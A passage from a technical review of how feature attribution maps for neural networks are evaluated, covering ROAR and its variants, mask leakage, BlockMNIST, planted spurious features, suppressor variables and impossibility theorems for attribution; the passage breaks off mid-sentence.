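No method was best throughout. Integrated Gradients did well on film reviews with both networks but worse than random masking on SNLI with the LSTM. A ranking of methods obtained with one network and task is therefore a poor guide to another. (The last figure in the table is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −77 to −10.)

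The hospital records average more than 2,000 tokens and repeat much of their information. On these records, gradient scores appeared no better than random masking under ordinary ROAR, but they did much better for both networks under recursive ROAR, which recomputes the scores. So redundancy can distort ROAR for deep networks too, at least on text.

Masking 10% at a time still leaves some redundancy. With Integrated Gradients and RoBERTa on the hospital records, masking the first 10%, about 51 tokens, lowered performance to 65%. Masking only ten tokens, with retraining after each one, lowered it to 55%.

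The recursion solves one problem but moves the test further from the original network, because every map after the first round explains a retrained network. Madsen and colleagues accept this and say that their test evaluates an architecture, not a specific trained model. In the earlier three-feature example, the recursion would give the correct gradient map the best possible score, which ordinary ROAR didn't. But the fixed map, which ignores the network, would get the same score.

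They also say that a poor result, which was inconclusive under ordinary ROAR, is now evidence against the method. That is too strong, because masking can also create clues, as it did with the wheels of cars and bicycles in Cai and colleagues' example. Madsen and colleagues describe a map that marks "and" as important only in positive reviews, so any "and" left after masking indicates a negative review. With RoBERTa on bAbI-3, performance did rise slightly at 60% masking. They compute their scores for the correct label, which makes such leaks easier.

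### What the mask gives away

The positions of the deleted features can reveal the label too. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that a retrained model gets additional cues from the positions of the missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues worked out how this affects the score in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022).

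Rong and colleagues analyze mutual information in place of accuracy, because more information about the class nearly always allows higher accuracy. Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, measures in bits how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. If two classes are equally common, a picture provides one bit about the class when it identifies the class with certainty, and zero bits when it leaves both classes equally likely.

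Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask, and $x'$ the picture after deletion and filling. One can count the information in $x'$ and $M$ together by starting with either of them, which gives

$$I(x';C) + I(C;M \mid x') = I(C;M) + I(C;x' \mid M)$$

and therefore

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{result of ROAR}} = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

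The feature information is what the remaining pixels add for someone who already knows the mask, and ROAR should measure this term. The mask information is what the mask reveals on its own. The mitigator is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the altered picture, so it is large when the deletions are hard to spot.

Rong and colleagues illustrate the leak with a task in which the class is the side of the picture that contains an object. A correct map marks the object, and ROAR paints it grey. The rest of the picture contains no information about the class, so the feature information is 0. The grey patch reveals which side the object was on, so the mask information is 1 bit. The mitigator is 0 because the patch is visible. The result is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit, so the new network can be right every time and the correct map gets the worst possible score. If the filling were invisible,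 the mitigator would be 1 bit and the result would be 0, as it should be.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show how large the leak can be. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, as black-and-white pictures with none of the original pixel values. With masks from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. A second, small network learned to identify the pixels that had been replaced by the average colour with almost no mistakes, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

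This shows that a network retrained under ROAR could use information in the mask, though not that it does. It could also explain the oddest result in Hooker and colleagues' experiment, in which deleting the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest in each bird photograph hardly lowered accuracy. If SmoothGrad's masks trace the shape of a bird, the retrained network may recognise the species partly from the outline of the deleted area.

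### A filling that is hard to notice

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by making the deletions less conspicuous. Their method, noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours count twice as much as the diagonal ones:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x$$

If neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations have to be solved together. For example, suppose two pixels $a$ and $b$ lie side by side and both are missing. The known neighbours contribute 50 to $a$ and 70 to $b$, so

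$$a = 50 + \tfrac{b}{6}, \qquad b = 70 + \tfrac{a}{6}$$

which gives $a \approx 63.4$ and $b \approx 80.6$. Finally, the method adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their being exact averages.

The pictures now look more like the ones the original network trained on, so Rong and colleagues asked whether retraining was still necessary. They ranked eight attribution methods under each version of the test and compared the rankings. The table shows the rank correlations on CIFAR-10, where 1 means that two rankings put the methods in the same order.

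| Rankings compared | Average colour | Noisy linear filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant pixels removed first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least relevant pixels removed first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, the ranking of methods depended on the order of removal. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version ranked worst when the most relevant pixels were removed first and best when the least relevant were removed first. With the new filling, it ranked best in both orders.

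Because retraining now made little difference to the rankings, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the resulting test ROAD ("remove and debias"). Evaluating Integrated Gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD, about 0.9% of the 3,903 seconds it took with ROAR. ROAD also tests the original network, so the objection that the test describes a different model no longer applies.

However, two tests can agree and still be wrong, since they can share a bias. The linear filling may introduce such a bias, because it can restore an isolated pixel quite accurately from its neighbours but not the middle of a large hole. A map whose deletions form solid patches should therefore destroy more of the picture than one with the same number of scattered deletions, whichever pixels the network uses.

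### Why blurry maps do well

Song and colleagues studied this bias, and the 2026 version of their paper distinguishes two quantities that readers can confuse when interpreting a good ROAR score. Let $X$ be the picture, $Y$ its label, $A$ the attribution map and $X'$ the picture after deletion. Let $Z$ be the trained network together with the choice of attribution method. The first quantity, $I(Z;A \mid X)$, is the information the map carries about $Z$ for a given picture, and it is zero if the map would be the same for every network and method. The second, $I(X';Y)$, is the information $X'$ still carries about the label, and ROAR depends on this quantity.

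Suppose someone processes a map without looking at the network, the picture or the label, for instance by blurring it. If $\tilde{A}$ is the processed map, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality guarantees that

$$I(Z;\tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the network, but Song and colleagues prove with a two-bit example that such processing can still improve the ROAR score.

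The picture is $X = (X_1, X_2)$, two independent coin tosses that come up 0 or 1, and the label is $Y = X_1$. A third coin toss sets $Z$ to 1 or 2, which determines the feature that the map marks as important:

$$A = (2, 1) \text{ if } Z = 1, \qquad A = (1, 2) \text{ if } Z = 2$$

Anyone who sees the map can determine $Z$, so the map carries one bit of information about $Z$. ROAR deletes the top half of the features by setting the higher-scored one to zero. If $Z = 1$, the result is $(0, X_2)$, which contains no information about the label. If $Z = 2$, the result is $(X_1, 0)$, which still determines the label. A network trained on this mixture can reach 75% accuracy, and $I(X';Y)$ is about 0.34 bits.

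Next, replace each map by

$$\tilde{A} = (A_1 + A_2,\; A_1 + A_2 - \varepsilon), \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1$$

The two scores always add up to 3, so the new map is always $(3, 3 - \varepsilon)$ and carries no information about $Z$. But ROAR now deletes $X_1$ every time and leaves $(0, X_2)$, which contains no information about the label. A retrained network can only guess, so the map gets the best possible ROAR score. The processing removed all the map's information about the model, and the result happens to be correct about the data.

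Song and colleagues tested whether this happens with real maps by smoothing them with a Gaussian filter, which averages nearby scores, and with max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest one around it. They made 81 comparisons, using three datasets (CIFAR-10, CUB-200 for birds and SVHN for house numbers), nine kinds of map and three fractions of deleted pixels. The table shows how often smoothing lowered the accuracy after retraining and so improved the map's score.

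| Test | Gaussian filter | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

Some of the improvements were small. Grad-CAM was the only method with no clear effect in either direction, probably because its maps are already coarse. The same bias may explain why smoothing helped Zhang and colleagues' InputIBA maps catch up with Grad-CAM.

The inequality alone doesn't show that these improvements are spurious. Flipping a mirrored map back also adds no information about the network, but it corrects the map. Similarly, averaging nearby scores may remove noise and bring the map's ranking closer to the truth.

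The random rectangles that Song and colleagues deleted from bird photographs give cleaner evidence, because they contain nothing to repair. Accuracy was lower with rectangles than with scattered pixels when 10% of the picture was removed (65.9% against 75.6%), when 50% was removed (28.2% against 71.0%) and when 90% was removed (5.3% against 62.0%). A rectangle can remove the whole bird, while scattered deletion leaves pixels throughout the picture.

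Song and colleagues also measured how blurry the unprocessed masks were, using total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is low for solid patches. Across the attribution methods, a linear fit on total variation explained 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the fraction deleted. They recommend reporting total variation alongside the score.

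### What this means for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad

The two methods that clearly did best in Hooker and colleagues' experiment deleted whole objects, while the others deleted scattered pixels. Neither of the controls, random pixels and an edge filter, deletes solid patches, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the two methods' advantage came from the shape of what they deleted.

Results from two bird datasets give a rough estimate of how much of VarGrad's lead over random pixels comes from the shape of the removed regions, although the datasets and the training differed. With 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy on Birdsnap was 29 points lower when VarGrad applied to gradients chose the pixels than when they were chosen at random. On CUB-200, accuracy was 57 points lower with random rectangles removed than with random pixels removed, so shape alone could account for VarGrad's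 whole lead. With only 10% removed, the differences were 18 points for VarGrad and 10 points for random rectangles, so shape seems to explain only about half of the lead at that level.

The rest of the lead suggests that the two winning methods put their patches in informative places. That is still a fact about the photographs, since a hand-drawn rectangle around the bird would probably do well too. It doesn't prove that the methods ignore the network, as they may delete whole birds because the network uses them.

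Rong and colleagues' results give another reason not to rely on the original ranking. With their filling, SmoothGrad ranked first and VarGrad last among the versions of Integrated Gradients, even with retraining. But SmoothGrad-Squared with Guided Backpropagation was among the best methods under ROAD, so its success doesn't depend entirely on grey fillings or training new networks. A better control for shape would delete pixels from each photograph using another photograph's map, which keeps the patches but breaks their connection to the picture.

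### Moving the picture instead of deleting pixels

Park and colleagues object to deletion for a different reason. ROAR either keeps a pixel or removes it, so it can't measure how strongly a map weights that pixel. Suppose two pictures differ by 1 in the first pixel and 2 in the second, and either pixel is enough to tell them apart. With either of the maps $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(2, 1, 0)$, the pictures become indistinguishable only after two deletions, so ROAR gives both maps the same score, although only the first matches the actual differences.

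GOAR, a geometric variant, avoids this by subtracting the whole map from the picture before retraining. In a test with artificial data, GOAR's scores got worse as more noise was mixed into a correct map, while those of ROAR and ROAD didn't change.

GOAR and ROAR were also tested on logistic regressions, whose weights give the correct attributions. On census data about income, GOAR's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the overlap between each attribution method's top features and the correct ones. For ROAR the correlation was −0.75. This comparison favours GOAR, because moving an input along the weights is the quickest way to change a logistic regression's output.

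GOAR still trains new networks, so the objection that they may differ from the original still applies. It also depends on the diffusion model that makes the shifted pictures look natural. When Park and colleagues left that step out, the new networks learned to recognise traces of the subtracted maps, and all the methods scored worse than a random map. Park and colleagues concede that deleting pixels is acceptable if the aim is only to rank them.

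### What ROAR's defenders can reply

Hooker and colleagues draw conclusions about the original network from a fall in accuracy after retraining, and part of that inference can be stated more firmly. If the original network classified a photograph correctly without using any of the deleted pixels, it would also classify the altered photograph correctly, and so could a new network that learned the same function. So if accuracy falls and the new network was trained as successfully as the original, the original must have used at least some of the deleted pixels.

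The argument is most useful when the deleted part is small. On Birdsnap, deleting the top 10% of pixels according to SmoothGrad-Squared with Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy from 66.65% to 38.80%. For many of those photographs, the original network must have depended on something in the deleted pixels. When 90% of the pixels are deleted, the same conclusion is almost uninformative. The argument doesn't show which of the deleted pixels the network used in either case, so a map can still be credited for highlighting a feature that the network ignored, as the fixed map was for $x_2$.

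The defenders can also cite Rong and colleagues' comparison. When the removed pixels were filled inconspicuously, new networks and the original ranked the eight methods similarly, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94. This suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from the grey pixels rather than from differences in what the networks had learned. But the evidence, including similar results on Food 101, comes from photographs, which may offer few alternative cues as clean as the corner marks that let a network ignore the digits.

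This defence applies only when accuracy falls. When accuracy stays high after retraining, a researcher can often tell whether the removed features were useless or redundant by running the same pictures through the original network, with the removed areas filled in inconspicuously. If the original network's score for the correct class drops sharply, the map probably marked something that network used, and the retrained network learned to do without it.

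## What the tests show when the used features are known

The disputes over randomization and retraining are hard to settle on ordinary photographs because nobody knows which features the network uses. Experimenters can instead create pictures in which only one part reveals the label. A network that classifies these pictures correctly must use that part, so if a map highlights another part, experimenters need to explain why.

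In 2021, Shah and colleagues found that gradient maps did badly on ordinary photographs under a variant of ROAR, and then built a dataset to find out why.

### Keeping the best pixels or the worst

Their variant, DiffROAR, compares the two ends of a single ranking. Let $\mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k)$ be the test accuracy of a new network trained on pictures that keep only the highest-ranked $k$ per cent of pixels, with all the others set to zero, and let $\mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$ be the same for the lowest-ranked $k$ per cent. Then

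$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means the pixels the map ranks lowest are more useful to a new network than those it ranks highest.

Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute size of the gradient, so the problem Cai and colleagues described with signed scores can't easily explain their results. DiffROAR was positive for fully connected networks on SVHN but mostly near zero on Fashion MNIST. It was negative for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10 (80,000 ImageNet photographs sorted into ten broad classes) whenever the researchers kept fewer than about 40% of the pixels.

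The results were much better for adversarially trained networks. In adversarial training, an algorithm slightly alters each training picture to cause errors, and the network learns to classify the altered pictures correctly. DiffROAR was positive for these networks at every fraction of kept pixels below 100%. When Shah and colleagues kept 20% of the pixels, ordinary DenseNet-121, Inception v3 and VGG-11 networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while adversarially trained versions scored about 15.

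DiffROAR shares ROAR's main weakness of assuming that new networks learn the same features as the original. Mask leakage could also affect it. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the gaps with random noise instead of zeros, but noise still shows a new network where the gaps are.

### A digit and a square

Shah and colleagues avoided retraining by building a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each picture stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 and an uninformative square in random order. Ordinary networks classified 99.99% of the test pictures correctly, and their predictions stayed the same on almost every picture when the researchers blanked the square. The gradient maps still highlighted both the digit and the square.

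To test whether feature leakage was the cause, they made a second version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. They kept the square, the architectures and the gradient formula the same. The gradient maps now highlighted only the digit. This is good evidence for leakage, because only the position of digits in the rest of the data had changed. Position mattered to these networks, since their accuracy fell to about 55% on pictures with the digit at the bottom, where guessing would give 50%.

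Even when the order was random, the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted the digit and left the square dark. Shah and colleagues got the same pattern with other pairs of digits and with all ten.

Leakage also occurs with attribution methods other than gradients. On ordinary networks, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion all highlighted the square as well as the digit. Relevance propagation sometimes highlighted only the square, and with the ResNet-18 it still highlighted the square when the digit was always on top.

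The result for occlusion is surprising because occlusion is itself an intervention that covers one patch at a time and measures the change in the network's output. This may be because covering part of the square changes the class score slightly without changing the predicted class, and drawing the map on its own brightness scale makes these small changes visible. Leakage isn't inevitable, since Yona and Greenfeld also joined photographs in random order, and their gradient maps highlighted only the half that determined the label.

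### Ten numbers

Shah and colleagues proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Each input has $d$ blocks of numbers. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and a fixed pattern multiplied by $y$ appears in one of the first $d/2$ blocks, chosen at random. The other blocks contain only faint noise.

The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer and an unlimited number of units. Earlier work by Chizat and Bach shows that if training such a network converges, it leads to a max-margin classifier, one that makes its least confident correct answer as confident as possible for weights of a given size. If the noise is weaker than $1/(10d)$, there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient has the same nonzero size in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero in the rest. The gradient therefore can't show which block contains the pattern. (The theorem doesn't exclude other max-margin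 classifiers without this defect.)

With ten single numbers and no noise, one of the first five numbers equals the label and the other nine are zero. Let $s$ be the sum of the first five. Apart from a constant factor, the classifier in the proof is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s)$$

For the input $(0,0,1,0,0,0,0,0,0,0)$, the first five numbers sum to 1 and the output is 2. Lowering any one of them by 0.1 reduces the output to 1.8, because only their sum matters. All five therefore get the same gradient, although only the third carries the label. The last five numbers correctly get zero.

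Shah and colleagues then trained real networks with 10,000 hidden units on this data. Ordinary training gave equal gradients on the first five numbers, as the theorem predicts. Adversarial training gave a gradient that stood out only at the number carrying the label. They conjecture that this kind of training leads to a network with separate units for each number:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1)\big]$$

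For the same input, the output is again 2 and the slope at the third number is 3. The slope at every other number is zero, because the units for those numbers stay off until their number moves more than a third away from zero. Shah and colleagues prove that this network's gradient highlights the right number, but they don't prove that adversarial training produces this network.

### Whether such a gradient is wrong

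The gradient correctly measures how the output responds to tiny changes in both ten-number networks. A small change at an empty position changes the first network's output but not the second's. Adversarial training therefore produces a different network, whose output doesn't respond to tiny changes at empty positions, rather than repairing the gradient method.

Shah and colleagues grant that it seems natural in hindsight for a gradient to react to an empty position where a digit could appear. But they object that people use maps to find out which parts of a picture mattered for its classification, and anyone who reads a BlockMNIST map this way will conclude that the square mattered.

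*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a possibility that complicates this objection. Suppose every picture in one class has a watermark at the top and every picture in the other has one at the bottom. A network could then classify a picture by the absence of a watermark at the top, and in that case a map that highlights the empty top edge is correct. The paper therefore counts a highlight as correct if it falls anywhere that the label could affect the picture. By that standard, both blocks of BlockMNIST are acceptable places to highlight.

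Blanking the square can't rule out that the network relies on the absence of a digit there, because a blank square has no digit either. A researcher could instead replace the square with a digit of the other class. If the prediction changed, that would show that the network is sensitive to what appears there, but the original square would still not be evidence for either class. A map that highlights the square could help someone who wants to know how to change the prediction but mislead someone who wants to know what the network found in the picture.

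Multiplying by the input solves the problem in the ten-number example. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both give the whole score to the third number because the other nine are zero. The same step doesn't help on BlockMNIST because the lines of the square aren't zero.

### Pasted dogs

BlockMNIST pictures are very simple, so researchers have also planted features in photographs. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They combined ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 pictures for each pair, and trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing one part of the picture at a time confirmed that each network relied on the part it had to name:

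| Test pictures | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Yang and Kim required only that a dog be brighter in the object classifier's map than in the scene classifier's. They didn't claim to know how bright it should be in either. Of the attribution methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two classifiers, and Guided Backpropagation maps changed little.

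A second measure used only the scene classifier. The pasted object should get a lower average score than the scenery it covers, because the classifier did slightly better without the object. Grad-CAM and plain gradients met this expectation most often.

The third measure uses a picture of a dog whose pixels were adjusted until adding it to a scene hardly changed any of a network's class scores. An accurate map should hardly change either. But for more than 80% of the pictures, most methods, though not gradients or Grad-CAM, gave the region a much higher attribution when the dog was added. Methods that multiply by the input, including Integrated Gradients, are especially likely to fail here because the dog is plainly visible in the input.

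Gradients did well on the second and third measures but poorly on the first, so the ranking of methods depends on the measure even when the features are planted.

In another experiment, Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every bamboo forest and varied how many of the other scene classes also had dogs. Taking the dog out lowered accuracy on forests from 97% to 78% when only the forests had dogs, but only from 95% to 93% when all ten classes had them. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's effect on accuracy.

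Zhou and colleagues object that planting a feature doesn't force a network to use it, because a scene classifier could rely on the scenery alone. The dataset does allow this, but the fall from 97% to 78% shows that Yang and Kim's network relied partly on the dog.

### Making the planted feature the only clue

Zhou and colleagues removed the doubt by making the rest of the picture useless. They took photographs of two bird species and assigned each photograph a new label by a coin toss. Then they altered only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colours. If the original label survives with probability $r$, a network that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most

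$$\max(r,\; 1 - r)$$

With a coin toss, $r = 0.5$ and the limit is 50%. A network that scores 95% must therefore be using the alteration.

They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70% of which passed 95%. For these they calculated the share of the total attribution that fell within the altered region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the picture. Scores spread evenly over the picture would have given 40%.

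Faint background scores can lower this measure substantially. Suppose the altered region covers 5% of the pixels and each pixel there scores 10, while every other pixel scores 1. A viewer would immediately see the right region, but its share is only $50/(50 + 95)$, or about 34%. The results show that a large part of the attribution fell outside the altered region, but a viewer might still have noticed the watermark in some maps.

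Other results depend less on this choice. A network had to rely more on the alteration as its accuracy rose during training, yet the share barely rose for most combinations of method and alteration. The maps also revealed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. In 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed found a similar asymmetry in a language model, where SHAP detected added sentiment words much better than deleted ones.

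Zhou and colleagues used the same design on beer reviews, where the only clue to the label was whether the articles were "the" or "a". The network was more than 97% accurate. Its attention weights determine how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, and people sometimes treat such weights as attributions. The articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

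One recommendation is that, before anyone relies on a map, the developer trains a network that must use a known artefact and checks whether the chosen method finds it. *AttributionLab* (2023) goes further and uses fully synthetic test settings. These make the correct attributions certain, but the paper acknowledges that they may look primitive compared with real data and networks.

### Finding a flaw that nobody has described

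People often use attribution maps to look for flaws they haven't thought of. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted several kinds of flaw and tested whether the maps exposed them. In one experiment, they placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy.

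The maps were first compared with a mask that marks the whole background and nothing else. The structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for most methods, but only 0.06 for SmoothGrad-Squared and 0.08 for VarGrad. With a second mask, which weights the background by the method's own map of the scene without the dog, VarGrad had the highest similarity, 0.98. This second comparison is a weak test. An edge filter would probably do well too, because its output for the background is nearly the same with or without the dog.

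Zhou and colleagues also dispute the first mask. They trained a network on the same data, and it was accurate on the animals alone, the backgrounds alone and both together. If the 2020 network was similar, a correct map could highlight some of the animal as well.

Maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each mislabelled picture's map with the map of the same picture from a network trained on the correct label. The two maps were similar for every method, with scores between 0.73 and 0.99. In a study with 54 people, most participants who saw maps of the network that relied on backgrounds noticed that the highlights weren't where they expected, but they didn't firmly reject the network. For the other flaws, participants relied mainly on the network's wrong predictions.

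Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a stronger check of what the network relied on. They added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of one age group before training. After training, they pasted the tag onto X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups, and counted how often the network switched its prediction to the tagged group. They called a network spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every artefact they tested. This check tests the trained network directly, so it doesn't depend on what the network could have learned instead.

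The table gives the SSIM for the hospital tag. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map of a tagged X-ray, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged X-ray, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks' maps of an untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

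All four methods highlighted the tag in the network that relied on it and, less strongly, in the network that ignored it. On photographs of dogs, the gradient maps were even closer to the ideal map for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

Guided Backpropagation detected the tag best in the spurious network, although it had done poorly on randomization tests. It also had the highest false-alarm score, as expected from a method that tends to reproduce the input image.

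The last row simulates a developer who has only X-rays without the tag. The two networks' Guided Backpropagation maps look much alike. Their gradient maps differ more, but some of the difference may be noise, and a developer with only one network has no second map for comparison. When the planted artefact was a blurred background instead of a tag, all four methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

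A study with 200 people gave a similar result. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a network. Without an explanation, the median rating for the spurious network was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible artefacts. The only group to reject the network had received a warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some types of explanation may detect an unknown artefact, and proposes a measure for comparing all types in that setting.

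### A feature the network needs although it reveals nothing about the label

In these experiments, the typical error is to highlight a feature that the network ignores. A map can also look wrong when it is right about the network, as it would if it highlighted the input that Kindermans and colleagues' linear model needed only to cancel noise. For example, let $x_1$ be the weight of some flour and its bowl together, and $x_2$ the weight of the empty bowl. If the choice of bowl has nothing to do with the amount of flour, the best model for the weight of the flour is still

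$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2$$

Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the classical definition of a suppressor as a variable that is uncorrelated with the outcome but improves a regression when added to it.

The gradient map is $(1, -1)$, so it ranks the two features equally. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats this as a failure, because people take a high score to mean that the feature is related to the outcome. A doctor might try to treat a patient by changing a suppressor, which would alter the model's prediction but not the disease.

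The weight on a suppressor can even exceed the weight on the informative feature. In an example by Haufe and colleagues from 2014, which *Explainable AI needs formalization* restates, $x_1$ is the label plus noise and $x_2$ is a second noise correlated with the first. If the noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best linear model satisfies

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

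With $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.9$, the weight on the uninformative feature is 3.6 times as large as the weight on the informative one.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for many popular methods on a similar two-class problem. Most of the methods give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the noises are correlated.

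Whether this is an error depends on what the map is for. The model uses $x_2$, so a map that left it out would be wrong about the model. ROAR also assigns $x_2$ some importance. If the flour and bowl weights have equal variance, a linear model retrained without $x_2$ can explain only half of the variance in the flour's weight, while the original explains all of it. A feature that carries no information by itself can therefore be informative in combination with others.

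Neuroscientists often want to know which signals are related to the outcome, so they convert a linear model's weights with a formula from Haufe and colleagues. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to recordings of the brain's magnetic field:

$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_s^{-1}$$

Here $W$ holds the weights, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the features and $\Sigma_s$ is the variance of the target. If the flour and the bowl each have variance 1,

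$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The suppressor, $x_2$, now has a score of zero. This accurately describes the data but not the model, whose output falls if $x_2$ rises while $x_1$ stays the same.

### What some maps can't guarantee

These failures concern particular networks and datasets. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit for methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the same score as it would if the method were applied to its function alone.

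The theorem concerns changes near the input. A user wants to decide between two hypotheses about a feature, for example that raising it slightly raises the output or that it lowers it. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user cares about.
- The model could be any function with the hypothesised behaviour near the input and a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

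Let specificity be the probability of correctly accepting the first hypothesis and sensitivity the probability of correctly accepting the second, each for the least favourable model. For any rule that uses only the feature's scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no such rule can guarantee a better combination than guessing.

Three functions of a single input show why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

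| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of raising the input slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 and beyond | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 1.5 at the halfway point, then falls steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| Rises to 1 at the halfway point, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | No effect |

With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the two outputs, so all three functions get a score of 1. In general, one can give the score any value by changing the model farther from the input while keeping its behaviour near the input the same.

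Attribution maps can still be useful despite the theorem. In the table, the score of 1 is exactly the effect of removing the feature by replacing the input with the baseline, though a score may not match that effect when several features interact. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues show can reliably detect sensitivity to small enough changes. And it concerns the worst case, so the networks people train in practice might be easier to explain.

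They therefore tested trained networks on eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted both the direction of the effect and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image results may be less damaging than they seem, because the features were single pixels and people usually care about larger regions.

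*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features separately can fail even for very simple functions if a single group of features is correlated. It also shows that scoring whole groups can avoid the problem.

Bilodeau and colleagues' own alternative is to query the network directly. To find out whether it is sensitive to a feature, one tries $n$ random values of the feature within a distance $\delta$ and checks whether the output changes. This works if the output can't change more than $L$ times as fast as the input. A change that reaches size $\varepsilon$ somewhere must then be noticeable over a stretch of values about $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, and random trials will eventually land there. The test never reports a sensitivity that doesn't exist, and it finds a real one with probability

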